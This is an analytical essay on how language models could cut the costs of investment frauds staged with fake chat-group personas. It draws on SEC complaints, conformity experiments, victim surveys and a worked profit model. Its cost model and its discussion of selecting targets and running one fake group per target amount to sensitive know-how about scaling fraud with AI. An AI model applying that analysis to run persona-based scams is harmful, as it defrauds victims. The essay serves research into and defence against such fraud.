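# How language models change the economics of fraud staged with many fake personas

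## How a staged investment group works

A staged investment group is a chat group, usually on WhatsApp or a similar app, in which most or all members, apart from the people it is meant to defraud, are fake. Each fake member is a persona, an invented person with a name, picture, history and writing style, whom someone else operates. The personas one operation shows to the same target are that operation's cast. A target is anyone the operation is trying to defraud, and a victim is a target who has lost money or data.

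The fake personas are there to provide social proof, since people tend to take what others appear to do or believe as evidence of what is right or safe. A chat full of strangers who post their profits from a trading platform week after week is harder to dismiss than one stranger who recommends it, particularly when nobody in the chat objects.

Frauds of this kind have three stages. The fraudsters draw the target into a conversation (contact), give the target reasons to believe in the offer (trust-building), and take the target's money, often several times (extraction). Some writers call these stages hook, line and sinker, or ping, zing and sting. Until recently, people had to write all the messages. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write and translate them on instruction. Some language models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download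 one and run it without the maker seeing how they use it.

### One fraud, from the advertisement to the last fee

In December 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed suit in Colorado against Morocoin Tech Corp. and six other companies. The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) describes nearly every step of the alleged fraud. The SEC alleges that four of the companies ran investment clubs, three ran crypto trading platforms, and together they took at least $14 million from American investors between January 2024 and January 2025.

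The fraudsters first reached people through social media advertisements. Some of these used deepfakes, videos in which AI imitates a real person's face and voice, of prominent financial professionals. People who responded ended up in a WhatsApp group with a name like AI Wealth or Lane Wealth. Other targets first get a text message or find that a stranger has added them to a chat, according to the *Investor Alert* on such groups from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

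Two personas led each club. A "professor" posted commentary on the economy and stocks, and an "assistant" dealt with the members day to day. Both recommended trades that they said came from AI-generated "signals". Other members posted screenshots of winning trades and praised the signals.

The SEC alleges only that at least some of the other members' screenshots "appear" to have come from people who were in on the scheme. The rest may have come from victims, who had an honest reason to share gains they believed were real. So nobody outside the operation knows how many members were in on it, and a staged group can probably use its own victims, without their knowledge, to make the scheme more convincing.

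Next the professors and assistants promoted crypto trading and sent members of AI Wealth and Lane Wealth to the Morocoin platform, which looked like a real exchange, with live prices and account balances. Investors sent money by wire, by crypto transfer or in cash to a courier. They saw the same amount appear in their accounts, then rise and fall with the professor's trades. According to the SEC, no trades took place. The AI Wealth professor also vouched for the platform's two licences. One did not exist, and the other was a routine registration, which was not evidence that the business was honest.

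Investors put in larger sums after May 2024, when the clubs began to promote "security token offerings", which they likened to a new company's stock-market debut. The first token, NNET, was supposedly issued by a brain-computer-interface company, which did not exist. One investor bought at $2 a token and saw the price in his account pass $16. The next offering was for a satellite company that did not exist either, and the AI Wealth assistant told one investor to put in at least $1 million. To reach that amount, he took out a fake loan through Morocoin of 214,619 USDT, a crypto asset that tracks the dollar. He came to believe that his stake had grown to about $28 million.

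When investors asked for their money, the platforms told them to repay their loans first, with funds from outside the account. The AI Wealth professor presented repayment as a fight for the club's reputation, and the Lane Wealth assistant warned that the club, as guarantor, would go bankrupt unless everyone paid. These appeals made repayment seem like something members owed one another. Then, in June 2024, Morocoin announced that the SEC was investigating it and would freeze all accounts for about three years. It gave investors ten days to withdraw and offered to speed things up for a fee. Some paid, but none of them got any money out, and eventually the platforms cut them off.

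The SEC attributes most of the losses to the token offerings and the fees. AI Wealth's group had been running since January and the first offering came in May, so the operation had to keep up about four months of conversation before the stage that earned most of the money.

The operation could afford this because each victim lost so much. The SEC traced about $7.4 million in crypto losses to 57 investors and about $6.6 million in ordinary currency to 26. Some people may be in both counts, so the average loss was between roughly $170,000 and $250,000. These figures cover only the investors the SEC had identified by then, and it may have found those with the biggest losses first. Still, when losses are this large, a fraud does not need many people to pay.

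The operation also appears to have reused its material. AI Wealth and Lane Wealth stopped in June 2024, and two new clubs started in July with new platforms. In January 2025 those platforms posted much the same notice about an SEC investigation, with the same periods of ten days and three years. One person in Beijing paid to register three of the four clubs. Reusing a website or a script costs almost nothing, but the conversation has to start afresh with each new set of targets, which takes labour every time if people conduct it.

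It is unclear who did the work. Some of the money passed through accounts of Chinese or Burmese individuals in Southeast Asia, a region with many scam compounds. These are guarded sites where large numbers of workers, some of them trafficked, carry out online fraud. The SEC does not allege that a compound ran these clubs, and all seven defendants are companies.

### Later suits, and what courts have decided

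Two suits that the SEC filed in Manhattan in September 2026 have the same outline. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) examines the complaint against Cryptoaiml Ltd. and an affiliated foundation. The SEC accuses them of taking about $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. The leader of their "Citadel AI Community" chat allegedly stole the identity of the president of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, using biographical details from the firm's website. His "assistant" told investors she was a Harvard graduate from Miami. Supposedly, the signals were 98 percent accurate and the firm would bear up to 90 percent of the risk.

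Cryptoaiml also shows how easily a fraud can give a fake company official paperwork. According to the SEC, within 14 days of incorporating, the company had filed a notice of a securities offering with the SEC and registered with the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau. It then showed investors both filings as proof of certification. The executive named on the SEC form, "James Peat", does not appear to exist. Investors who tried to withdraw money were told that their accounts were "locked" and that they would have to pay extra to unlock them.

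The companion suit is against TSAI Pro Ltd. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that the platform promised customers profits from renting AI bots that would trade for them, and that customers lost more than $2.5 million. It also reports the clearest allegation of fake personas in any of these cases, that chat participants posed as fellow investors, wrote about their big gains and encouraged others to invest. IBTimes UK's *Fake SEC Credentials and AI Trading Bots Allegedly Tricked Investors* (2026) puts the combined losses in the two suits at $15.3 million or more.

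The SEC brought a bigger case on 19 November 2026. According to CoinLab's *SEC charges eight entities over alleged $37M crypto scheme* (2026), it accuses eight companies of taking at least $37 million from more than 1,500 investors through four successive pairs of advisers and platforms between August 2024 and May 2026. That is roughly $25,000 per investor, compared with about $40,000 for Cryptoaiml. Both are far below the Morocoin average, though the SEC may have counted victims differently in each case.

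Very little of this has been proved. Romero notes that no court had ruled on the Cryptoaiml allegations, and CoinLab says the same about the November suit. In the Morocoin case, the SEC (2025) asked for injunctions, penalties and the return of the platforms' gains. One of the Morocoin clubs, AI Investment Education Foundation, has since lost a separate case. The SEC (2026) announced that in April 2026 a Colorado court ordered the club to pay $1,182,254 over false statements in a form it had filed as an investment adviser, not over the WhatsApp group. The court entered the judgment by default because the club failed to answer the case.

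In June 2026, a New York court entered another default judgment, against four companies and two individuals, over NanoBit, an allegedly fake crypto platform at the centre of a relationship scam (SEC, 2026). Because a default judgment settles liability without a trial, it does not establish how the operation ran its personas.

In these complaints, AI is mostly part of what the fraudsters were selling. It supposedly generated the trading signals, ran the rented bots, and valued an imaginary satellite company at $20 billion. The SEC lists the Morocoin clubs' claim to have signal software among their false statements. It alleges that the operation itself used AI only in deepfake advertising. It does not allege that software wrote the professors' messages or played the other members, and the press accounts of the later suits don't mention this either. This is weak evidence that people wrote the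 messages, since the SEC can prove fraud without establishing who or what wrote them. Security researchers have claimed that software wrote messages or played members in a different group, OPCOPRO.

### The same cast in other frauds

In the closed investment group, the operators control both what the target hears and what the target's account displays. The SEC's *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams* warns that even an app from a well-known app store may show trading that is not legitimate. The deception doesn't depend on anything outside the operators' control, so the target can keep believing it until they try to withdraw money.

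The job scam uses fake colleagues instead of fake fellow investors. A message offers part-time online work, such as rating products or clicking through "optimisation" tasks, and the recruit joins a chat where others post their daily earnings. An app credits commissions, and the first small payout may be real. Then the tasks start to require deposits, each larger than the last. To make paying to work seem normal, the fake colleagues say they all paid the deposits and got their money back.

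A third variant uses a real share price. In a ramp-and-dump, as FINRA describes it, the group's leaders start with a well-known, heavily traded stock and later move members to a cheap one that few people trade. They tell members which broker to use, how much to buy, and at what time and price. The members' orders push the price up, and the fraudsters profit by selling their shares as it rises. Eventually the members find they cannot sell, and the price collapses. The leaders then often promise to win the money back if the members transfer more.

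This variant needs no fake platform, and the early gains can be real and held at the target's own broker, which makes them much better evidence than a number on a fake website. But the fraudsters need enough buyers acting together to move a market. According to FINRA, the FBI announced in July 2025 that complaints mentioning ramp-and-dump fraud had risen by at least 300 percent compared with 2024. The number of complaints depends on how many victims recognise the fraud and report it, so the number of schemes may have grown by more or less than that.

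Everyone who visits a public page sees the same fake reviews, and no persona has to hold a conversation. A shopper reads a few lines, looks at the rating and decides. The operation therefore needs many short, varied texts, whereas an investment group needs a few characters who stay consistent for months.

### The device before computers

Fraudsters used false enthusiasts long before these investment groups existed. A shill at a street card game bets, wins and walks away pleased, so that a passer-by thinks the game is beatable. American confidence men of the early twentieth century staged whole rooms for the same purpose. The linguist David Maurer, who learned their methods and slang from them, described the "big store" in *The Big Con* (1940). It was a false betting shop or brokerage, with clerks and a crowd of shills who placed and collected large bets with the house's own money. A "roper"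 found the victim and brought him in, and an "inside man" won his confidence. The victim won a little at first and then went home to fetch the rest of his money.

The parts closely match those in the Morocoin complaint. The advertisement replaces the roper, the professor is the inside man, and the rising balance on the platform replaces the small early win.

The crowd was an expensive part of the big store. The shills had to be paid, and they had to be in the room, dressed for the part, whenever a victim walked in. In a chat group, one worker with several phones can play several members, and the target has no way to see that they are the same person. But someone still has to write the messages, remember which member said what, and reply at a plausible hour in the target's language. A language model could take over these tasks, and the question is how much that would change the fraud.

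## Why agreement among apparent peers persuades people

How much language models could change this kind of fraud depends partly on how much more persuasive extra personas make it. If three fake members persuade a target about as well as ninety, software that can run ninety adds little to what a few workers with phones can already do. Psychologists have studied the effect of group size since the 1950s, mostly with tasks very different from investing.

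A stranger who recommends a trading platform has an obvious motive, but several fellow investors who recommend it seem to have none. Suppose people are twice as likely to report a successful withdrawal if the platform is honest as if it is a fraud. One report then doubles the odds that the platform is honest, and five reports from five unconnected people multiply the odds by 32. If one person wrote all five, they carry no more weight than a single report, and if that person runs the platform, they carry none. The target's reasoning can therefore be sensible even though it rests on the mistaken belief that the investors are separate people.

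Fake personas can also take the place of the friend or relative whom the target might have asked. A target may sensibly ask the group, "Has anyone here actually got their money out?", but in a staged group a fake persona will answer. *FIST* (2025), a framework for recording how frauds unfold, describes one such investment group on a messaging platform. When victims grew suspicious or hesitated, the fraudsters used fabricated testimonials or announced that the offer was about to close.

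### Asch's experiments with lines

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, the psychologist Solomon Asch (1955) reported what happens when everyone else in a room agrees on something false. He seated one student with a group of others, usually six to eight, whom he had secretly coached. Each said aloud which of three lines on one card was the same length as a line on another card. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people working without group pressure made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. The coached students all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds, and on those rounds the 123 subjects went along with them 36.8 percent of the time. About a quarter of the subjects never did, while some did nearly every time.

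People sometimes go along with a group without believing it is right. When Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, some who had yielded said they had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Others had not wanted to spoil his results, or thought the disagreement revealed some defect in themselves that they had to hide. Many suspected that the rest were just following the first speaker, but gave the wrong answer anyway.

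Psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, in which people act to avoid standing out or letting others down. A staged group can use both. Its members post profits as supposed evidence, and the Morocoin clubs applied normative pressure by appealing to targets to repay loans for the club's sake. However, a target who keeps quiet in the chat to avoid embarrassment has not yet lost anything. The operation needs the target to send money, usually while alone with a phone, so it probably has to change what the target believes.

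Later experiments mostly found a smaller effect than Asch did. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 experiments with the line task, covering 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, participants gave the majority's wrong answer 29 percent of the time, and 25 percent in the strictest replications. Individual experiments ranged from 0 to 60 percent. Conformity in the United States had fallen since the 1950s, and it tended to be higher in countries where people emphasize the group over the individual.

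In the American experiments, participants also conformed less when the majority came from a group they didn't belong to. This suggests that fraudsters can persuade more people by making personas resemble the target, in age or profession for example, as well as by adding more of them. But most participants in these experiments were students, who rarely have $200,000 to put into a crypto platform, so the results may not apply to people who do.

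### How many voices it takes

Asch also varied the number of coached students who gave the wrong answer:

| Number giving the wrong answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's errors (percent) | 3.6 | 13.6 | 31.8 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 31.2 |

One person had almost no effect, three had nearly the full effect, and adding more made little difference. If staged groups worked the same way, an operation would get most of the benefit from a few personas, and the other eighty-odd members of a large group would add little.

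Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, gives reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. He noticed that Asch's own reports give different sizes for the largest group, 16 in one version and between 10 and 15 in another. He then analysed 125 experiments with the line task and found that larger majorities produced only slightly more conformity when participants answered publicly, with each additional member raising it by 0.06 standard deviations when answers were given face to face. When participants answered privately in separate booths, each additional member raised conformity by about 0.09 standard deviations.

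A target who reads a chat on a phone and decides alone is closer to the person in the booth, which weakens the case that a handful of peers is enough. But only ten of the booth experiments had majorities of two or more. For those ten, a curve that flattens as the group grows fitted slightly better than a straight line. Bond's curve puts the effect at about 0.96 standard deviations for a majority of three, 1.3 for nine and 1.5 for ninety. The straight line gives 8.6 for ninety, which is too large to be credible. Apart from Asch's largest group, none of the 125 experiments used a majority of more than nine, so any figure for ninety is a guess based on the curve's shape.

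Another reason for caution is that the line task has an obvious right answer, and Bond expects group size to matter more when people depend on others to judge what is true. Few members of an investment club can judge a "security token offering" for themselves.

Money may also affect how much people conform. Asch's subjects lost nothing by being wrong, and Bond and Smith left out the few experiments that offered a reward for accuracy. Bond cites work by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman in which people relied more on the majority for difficult judgements than for easy ones, but only when accuracy was important to them. Judging an unfamiliar platform is both difficult and important, so people may still copy others when their savings are at stake. Unlike a laboratory subject, however, an investor has days or weeks to check with someone outside the group.

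The members also need to look like separate people. Bond describes a study by Wilder (1977), in which the same number of people had less influence when participants thought of them as a "discussion group" than when they thought of them as unconnected individuals. The opinions had all been formed before any discussion, so only the label differed. A club that constantly stresses its togetherness may therefore make its members' agreement less convincing, even as it adds to the pressure to fit in. Larger majorities also produced less conformity in four experiments where participants sat with the majority but answered privately. Bond suggests that so much agreement may have made people suspicious, but four experiments are too few to rely on.

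A large cast may still be useful in ways the conformity experiments did not test. It can keep a chat busy at all hours, bury an awkward question under new messages, and include at least one member whose circumstances resemble the target's. An operation could plausibly want ninety personas for these reasons.

### What one dissenter does

Unanimity influenced Asch's subjects far more than the size of the majority did. When one other person gave the correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. Dissent reduced errors even when the dissenter was wrong. In one version, Asch told the dissenter to pick a line even further off than the majority's choice, and subjects' errors fell to 9 percent. A dissenter whose wrong answer was closer to the truth than the majority's reduced the majority's effect by only about a third.

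The operators of a closed chat group can easily keep it unanimous. An administrator can remove a member who asks awkward questions, and the others may never learn why that person left. Operators have less control over who replies on a public page. This may be one reason these frauds move people from an advertisement into a private group before the serious selling starts. The move also hides the fraud from moderators.

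Asch also tested what happens when a subject loses an ally. With a partner who answered correctly for the first six rounds, 18 of 27 subjects stayed completely independent. When the partner then joined the majority, subjects' errors rose to about the level expected with no partner at all. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. So a member who voices doubts and later agrees with the others should not reassure anyone that the group tolerates honest criticism. The smaller rise after the partner left also suggests that a real friend's warning could still have some effect after the conversation ends, but Asch's sessions were short, and a staged group has months to weaken that effect.

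### False votes on a working website

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested false approval outside the laboratory, in an experiment that MIT News reported in 2013. Over five months, they altered the ratings of some of 101,281 comments on a news-sharing site similar to Reddit. A falsely favourable rating made the next viewer 32 percent more likely to rate the comment favourably and raised final ratings by 25 percent on average. Because the researchers chose the comments at random, the gap cannot be due to better writing.

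False negative ratings did not have the same lasting effect, because they attracted enough positive votes to cancel out the extra negative ones. The effect of false approval appeared for politics, culture and business, but not for economics, IT or general news. Duncan Watts of Microsoft Research, who was not involved, wondered whether users of this particular site were simply inclined to be positive.

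Voting is free, so the experiment is weak evidence of how readily people part with money, but it does show that a little fake approval can lead real people to add their own. In a staged group, a few early personas might be enough to get victims to post their own gains. The experiment's fake negative votes were corrected because many independent users could see the comment and respond. A staged group lacks these users because nearly everyone in it works for the operator.

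### The herd principle

Confidence tricksters learned much of this without experiments. *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) describes it as the "herd principle", by which even suspicious people relax when "everyone next to them appears to share the same risks". Stajano is a computer security researcher, and Wilson performed real cons on unsuspecting people for the BBC series *The Real Hustle*.

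Apparent financial risk is an important part of the principle. Asch's coached students only stated an opinion, whereas a shill appears to bet money. In the Monte, a street game in which players bet on which of three cards is the winner, several shills play different parts. One wins, and another loses an easy round in which the target had spotted the right card, so the target feels cleverer than the other players. If the target picks correctly, the shills place larger bets so that the dealer can refuse the target's. These parts all lead to the same conclusion, and they are harder to write than ninety messages of praise.

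Shills are also useful after a loss. In a currency-exchange trick, Wilson pretended to lose as much as the victims, so they felt less foolish for having missed the fraud. They can also keep doubters away from a victim. In New York, Wilson watched two shills keep a suspicious husband at the back of the crowd while his wife played, and she had lost all her money by the time the husband got her attention. Fraudsters who use a chat group don't need shills to block a suspicious spouse, because the spouse is not in the group.

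Stajano and Wilson think the shills matter at least as much as the sleight of hand. This expert opinion deserves some weight because it comes from someone who has performed the trick, but nobody ran the same game without shills to see how many fewer people would bet.

### What victims report

Surveys of people who have encountered a real scam provide more direct evidence, and they mostly suggest that having someone else to ask is important. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher et al., 2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau. The FINRA Foundation and the Stanford Center on Longevity were partners in the project. Of these respondents, 47 percent had not engaged with the fraudster, 30 percent had engaged but lost nothing, and 23 percent had lost money.

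Among people who engaged with an offer, those who discussed it with nobody were more likely to lose money, and so were those who had nobody to discuss it with. People who lost money were also modestly lonelier, scoring 4.5 against 4.0 on a scale from 3 to 9. These findings fit the idea that fake personas take the place of people the target might otherwise have consulted. But the survey cannot separate cause from effect. Someone who half-suspects a fraud may avoid the relative who would confirm it, fraudsters often tell targets to keep quiet, and losing money can itself leave people isolated.

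The survey does not show how much outside intervention helps. A fifth of those who engaged said that a bank, shop or other organisation had tried to stop them, and 51 percent of this group avoided losing money, which DeLiema and colleagues call promising. The figure for everyone who engaged was higher, at about 57 percent, but this comparison understates the effect of bank tellers, who usually step in when someone is about to pay. Prior knowledge has a clearer association with safety. Only 9 percent of people who had already heard of the scam lost money, compared with 34 percent of those who had not.

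One victim in the survey regretted not reading the comments "until it was too late". Reading what other people have written is good protection against most scams. A cast of fake personas is dangerous because it undermines this particular check.

People defrauded in investment groups may not fit the usual picture of a lonely victim who knows little about finance. Victims in the 2019 survey did worse than others on a short financial quiz, but investment-fraud victims made up less than 2 percent of the sample, or fewer than 30 people. DeLiema and colleagues note that in two earlier studies of investment fraud, people with greater financial literacy were more likely to be victims. People who lose six-figure sums presumably had savings and some interest in markets. Confidence is different from knowledge, though, and Financial Planning's *Highly confident investors struggle to detect fraud, FINRA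 finds* describes a FINRA Foundation study in which very confident investors had trouble recognising fraud.

Beliefs about the world may matter as well. DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Exposed to Scams*, surveyed 3,087 American adults, 19 percent of whom said they had lost money to a scam in the previous year. The rate was 25 percent among those who most strongly believed that one person gains wealth at another's expense, and 14 percent among those who believed it least. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, the researchers put the rates at 21 and 14 percent. They found no association between a tendency to comply with authority and losing money. They warn that losing money to a scam may have changed what people believe, which seems quite likely for this belief about wealth.

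According to the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, investment fraudsters groom victims by befriending and flattering them, making them feel indebted, and cutting them off from the people with whom they would normally talk about money. A staged group can isolate a target without explicitly demanding secrecy, because someone with a lively circle of fellow investors has less need to consult anyone else.

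Studies of victims' written accounts rarely isolate a group's role in the fraud. *Exploring the roles played by trust and technology* (Anderson, March and colleagues, 2024) analysed 200 testimonies from online forums, but focused on trusting relationships and technology in general. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) covers frauds in which someone befriends the target before introducing a false investment. Only 12 of its 146 victims were on Telegram, an app that hosts large group chats. Victims who write publicly about their experience may also differ from the many who tell nobody.

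Even an honest victim may not know what persuaded them. In Asch's experiments, everyone who yielded to the group underestimated how often they had done so. Subjects who had a truthful partner denied that he was the reason they had stayed independent, although errors were four times as common without one. A victim may sincerely remember trusting the professor and leave out the dozen strangers who seemed to trust him first.

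## What a cast of false members costs to run

The people who run a staged group need the cast to bring in more money than it costs, even if they do not know exactly how conformity grows with the size of a crowd. A simple model of the operation's finances shows which costs a language model reduces and how much difference that makes.

### Profit per target

On average, an operation's profit on each target is

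profit per target = qL(1 − f) − a − m − (F + Nk)/n

The last column of the table gives round numbers for a worked example. They do not come from a real operation.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | chance that a target pays | to be found |
| L | average loss of a target who pays | $5,000 |
| f | share of that loss that goes on laundering | 0.3 |
| a | cost of recruiting one target | $50 |
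| m | cost of individual conversation with one target | $100 with people, $5 with AI |
| F | cost of the script and the false platform | $200 |
| N | number of personas | 90 |
| k | cost of one persona's account over its life | $5 |
| n | number of targets who see the cast | 20 |

The break-even rate, q*, is the share of targets who must pay for the operation to cover its costs. Setting the profit to zero and solving for q gives

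q* = [a + m + (F + Nk)/n] / [L(1 − f)]

The top line is the cost per target. The bottom line is what the operation keeps from one payer after laundering, $3,500 in the example. The platform and the 90 accounts cost $650 together, or $32.50 for each of the 20 targets.

| Case | Recruiting | Conversation | Platform and accounts | Total per target | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People hold the conversations | $50 | $100 | $32.50 | $182.50 | 5.2% |
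| AI holds them | $50 | $5 | $32.50 | $87.50 | 2.5% |
| AI holds them, accounts cost $10 | $50 | $5 | $55 | $110 | 3.1% |

With people typing the messages, the operation needs about one payer in every group of 20 targets to break even. With AI, it needs one in every two groups, or 2.5 percent of targets. Most of that saving comes from the first cut in the price of conversation. Making conversation free would lower the break-even rate only to 2.4 percent, because recruiting and accounts would still cost $82.50 per target.

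The saving also matters less when each victim loses more. Cryptoaiml's investors lost about $40,000 each on average, according to the SEC's figures. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even rate is then 0.7 percent with people and 0.3 percent with AI. Long conversations with wealthy targets would cost more than $100, but an operation that earns this much per victim could already pay people to type. Cheap conversation makes more difference to frauds that take a few thousand dollars from each victim.

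In the model, cutting the cast from 90 personas to five saves $21.25 per target, so the other 85 recover their cost if they raise the share of targets who pay by about 0.6 percentage points. The conformity experiments differ too much from investing to establish whether the extra personas would do this, but the required increase is small enough that an operator could reasonably buy the accounts without much evidence that they help.

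### Where the labour goes

In a fraud run by people, most of the staff spend their time talking to targets. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking. Their compounds specialised in romance-baiting, or pig butchering, in which workers befriend each target over weeks or months. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff contacted targets and built their trust, while the rest handled extraction, laundering, management and technical systems.

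This means that about 260 people were doing work that consists largely of typing. Typing probably accounted for less than 87 percent of the division's spending, since a trafficked worker presumably costs less than a manager or a programmer. The figure also comes from a single division, and from a fraud in which every target has a separate conversation. In a staged group, the operation can show everyone the same messages.

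Those shared messages never needed much labour, because an operation can reuse them from one group to the next, as the Morocoin operation appears to have done. A Malaysian survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers received scripted dialogues to copy and paste. In the example, the script and platform add only $10 to the cost of each target, so even if AI supplied both for free, the break-even rate would fall by 0.3 percentage points. A better script that cost $2,000 would also come to $10 per target if the operation used it in ten groups of 20.

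Nobody can write the replies to individual targets in advance, because a target may ask how the profits are taxed in Portugal, send a picture of an error message, or ask late on a Sunday whether withdrawals are working. In the example, using AI to write these replies lowers the break-even rate by 2.7 percentage points, about nine times as much as making the script and platform free would. Answering live questions in the group chat takes the same kind of labour.

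### Whether trafficked workers are still cheaper than AI

Insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues in late 2024 and 2025 said their compounds had not automated more of the work mainly because of cost. Workers already used ChatGPT to polish and translate messages, but trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model to run the conversations through an API, the connection that lets software use a model directly.

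Model prices from late 2026 now make this hard to believe, at least for the text. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) had ten current models play a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. The same model also played the buyer. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 in total, or about 1.5 cents each for both sides. Four open-weight models, DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM, cost less than half a cent per payment obtained. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 13 cents per payment, largely because it usually ended up agreeing to let the buyer wait until delivery to pay.

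Squire's experiment is good evidence of what the text costs, but not of how often people would pay, because the buyers were programs instructed to want the furniture. The chats were also short. Buyers who paid typically did so by the third turn, whereas an investment group may work on a target for four months. Longer conversations also cost more per message, because the model processes the earlier messages, or a summary of them, each time it replies. But even if a four-month conversation cost a thousand times as much as one of Squire's, it would cost only $15, and the break-even rate in the example would be 2.8 percent.

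Chatterbox, a system built to waste fraudsters' time, gives some evidence of what longer conversations cost. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes how its language models posed as potential victims and kept up long exchanges with scammers on several platforms. It engaged more than 500 scammer accounts, and at peak use the models cost about $2 a day. If 50 conversations were open at the peak, each cost 4 cents a day, or about $5 over four months. Even if the entire $2 had gone to one conversation, four months would have cost $240. These figures exclude the time of the people who supervised Chatterbox.

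A compound would struggle to keep a worker for as little as AI costs. Gressel and colleagues describe workers who manage dozens of conversations at once. If a worker talks to 30 targets over four months, the $100 per target in the example comes to $25 a day. To match AI at $15 per target, the worker could cost at most $3.75 a day, or $1.25 if AI costs $5 per target. That amount would have to cover food, lodging, guards and whatever the compound paid to obtain the person.

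The true cost of a trafficked worker may still be well below $25 a day, because compounds recover part of what they spend by billing workers at inflated prices for amenities. One insider reported a charge for "breathing seaside air". At $10 a day, the cost per target is $40 and the break-even rate with human workers is 3.5 percent. Switching to AI then lowers that rate by one percentage point instead of 2.7.

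Software also needs people to build and maintain it. For their experiment, Gressel and colleagues had to build separate components to remember earlier chats, delay replies, add small typing errors and restart conversations that had gone quiet. If such a system cost $20,000 to build and maintain and spoke to 2,000 targets, it would add $10 per target. The operators of a compound that already has buildings and workers might not find the remaining saving worth a reorganisation, particularly as the workers can do other jobs. A small group without a compound gains much more, because it can now run conversations that used to require hundreds of people.

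### Which targets become worth pursuing

Cheaper conversation also changes whom fraudsters talk to. In 2012, before language models were an issue, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley set out the underlying argument in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* He asks why fraudsters who invent stolen millions and corrupt officials don't name a less notorious country. In one online collection of scam emails, 51 percent named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34 percent named another West African country.

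Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a correspondence that takes work. Someone who replies and becomes suspicious after two weeks has wasted two weeks of the fraudster's effort. An absurd story puts such people off at the start, so those who do reply are unusually likely to pay. A more believable email would attract more replies, including more from eventual victims, but the fraudster would make less money because of the extra work.

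Herley assumes that a fraction d of people would pay if the fraudster pursued them. Each of them brings a net gain of G, and each person who does not pay costs C. Pursuing everybody is then profitable only if

d > C/(G + C)

If 1 percent of people would pay, the gain G has to be more than 99 times the cost C. This is the same condition as the break-even rate above. G is what remains after paying for the attempt, so G + C corresponds to L(1 − f), and C to the full cost of a target.

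When pursuing everybody would lose money, the fraudster has to choose, and can only guess who will pay. A stricter choice wastes less effort but misses more people who would have paid. If t is the share of would-be payers the fraudster pursues, and w is the share of everyone else, the expected return per person in the population is

d·t·G − (1 − d)·w·C

The return is highest when relaxing the standard slightly more would bring in just enough extra payers to cover the extra wasted effort. At that point, t rises with w at a rate of [(1 − d)/d] × (C/G). When C falls, this rate falls, and the fraudster should become less choosy.

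Herley considers a fraudster who can tell a would-be payer from someone else 90 percent of the time. If 1 percent of people would pay, and the gain from each payer is nine times the cost of an attempt, the best strategy is to pursue 34 percent of would-be payers and 1.3 percent of everyone else. If the cost of an attempt falls to an eleventh, the best strategy is to pursue 82 percent of would-be payers and 18 percent of everyone else. In a population of 10,000, the fraudster first pursues about 160 people, of whom 34 pay, and after the fall in cost pursues nearly 1,900, of whom 82 pay. The success rate drops from 21 percent to about 4 percent, while total profit roughly triples. So a fall in the share of targets who pay would not show that AI had made a fraud less effective, because the operation could simply have become less selective.

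Gressel and colleagues found that compounds screen people this way. In the first few conversations, workers had to find out a target's age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then dropped people who had little money, replied rarely, kept expressing doubts or did not warm to the persona.

Cheap conversation has the most effect on how the operation treats people who are already in the group. By then it has paid for the advertisement and the accounts, so it only has to decide whether more conversation is worth the cost. If that conversation costs $100, it is worth continuing when the target has at least a 1 in 35 chance of paying. If it costs $5, a 1 in 700 chance is enough. Someone who says they want to check with their bank, or who answers once a week, would once have been a waste of a worker's time, but an AI system can keep writing to them for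 months.

AI also makes poorer targets profitable. If 5.2 percent of targets pay, the operation breaks even when victims lose an average of about $2,400, compared with $5,000 when it uses human workers. It can also profitably target people who speak a language for which it could not easily find workers.

Herley's model does not cover one reason for staged groups to remain selective about their targets. A doubtful target can voice those doubts in front of the others, and in Asch's experiments a single dissenter greatly weakened the majority's influence. An operation could avoid this by giving each target a separate group in which everyone else is fake. Accounts and scripts can be reused across groups, so if the same 90 accounts served 20 such groups, the cost of accounts per target would be the same as in one group with 20 targets. Running 20 live groups would take far more labour than running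 one if humans did the work, but little more if AI did. This is a forecast, and the groups in the SEC's cases contained several real investors. Separate groups would also lose the benefit of victims who sincerely post their own gains.

Luck also matters, especially for a small operation. Herley gives the example of a fraudster who expects one payer in every thousand attempts and spends $20 on each. The first thousand attempts have a 37 percent chance of producing no payer, which would leave the fraudster $20,000 down and unable to tell whether the plan was bad or just unlucky. In the worked example, if 5.2 percent of targets pay, about a third of 20-person groups will contain no payer. An operator loses $3,650 on such a group when people handle the conversation and $1,750 when AI does. Cheaper conversation therefore lets people with less money enter the business and survive a bad start.

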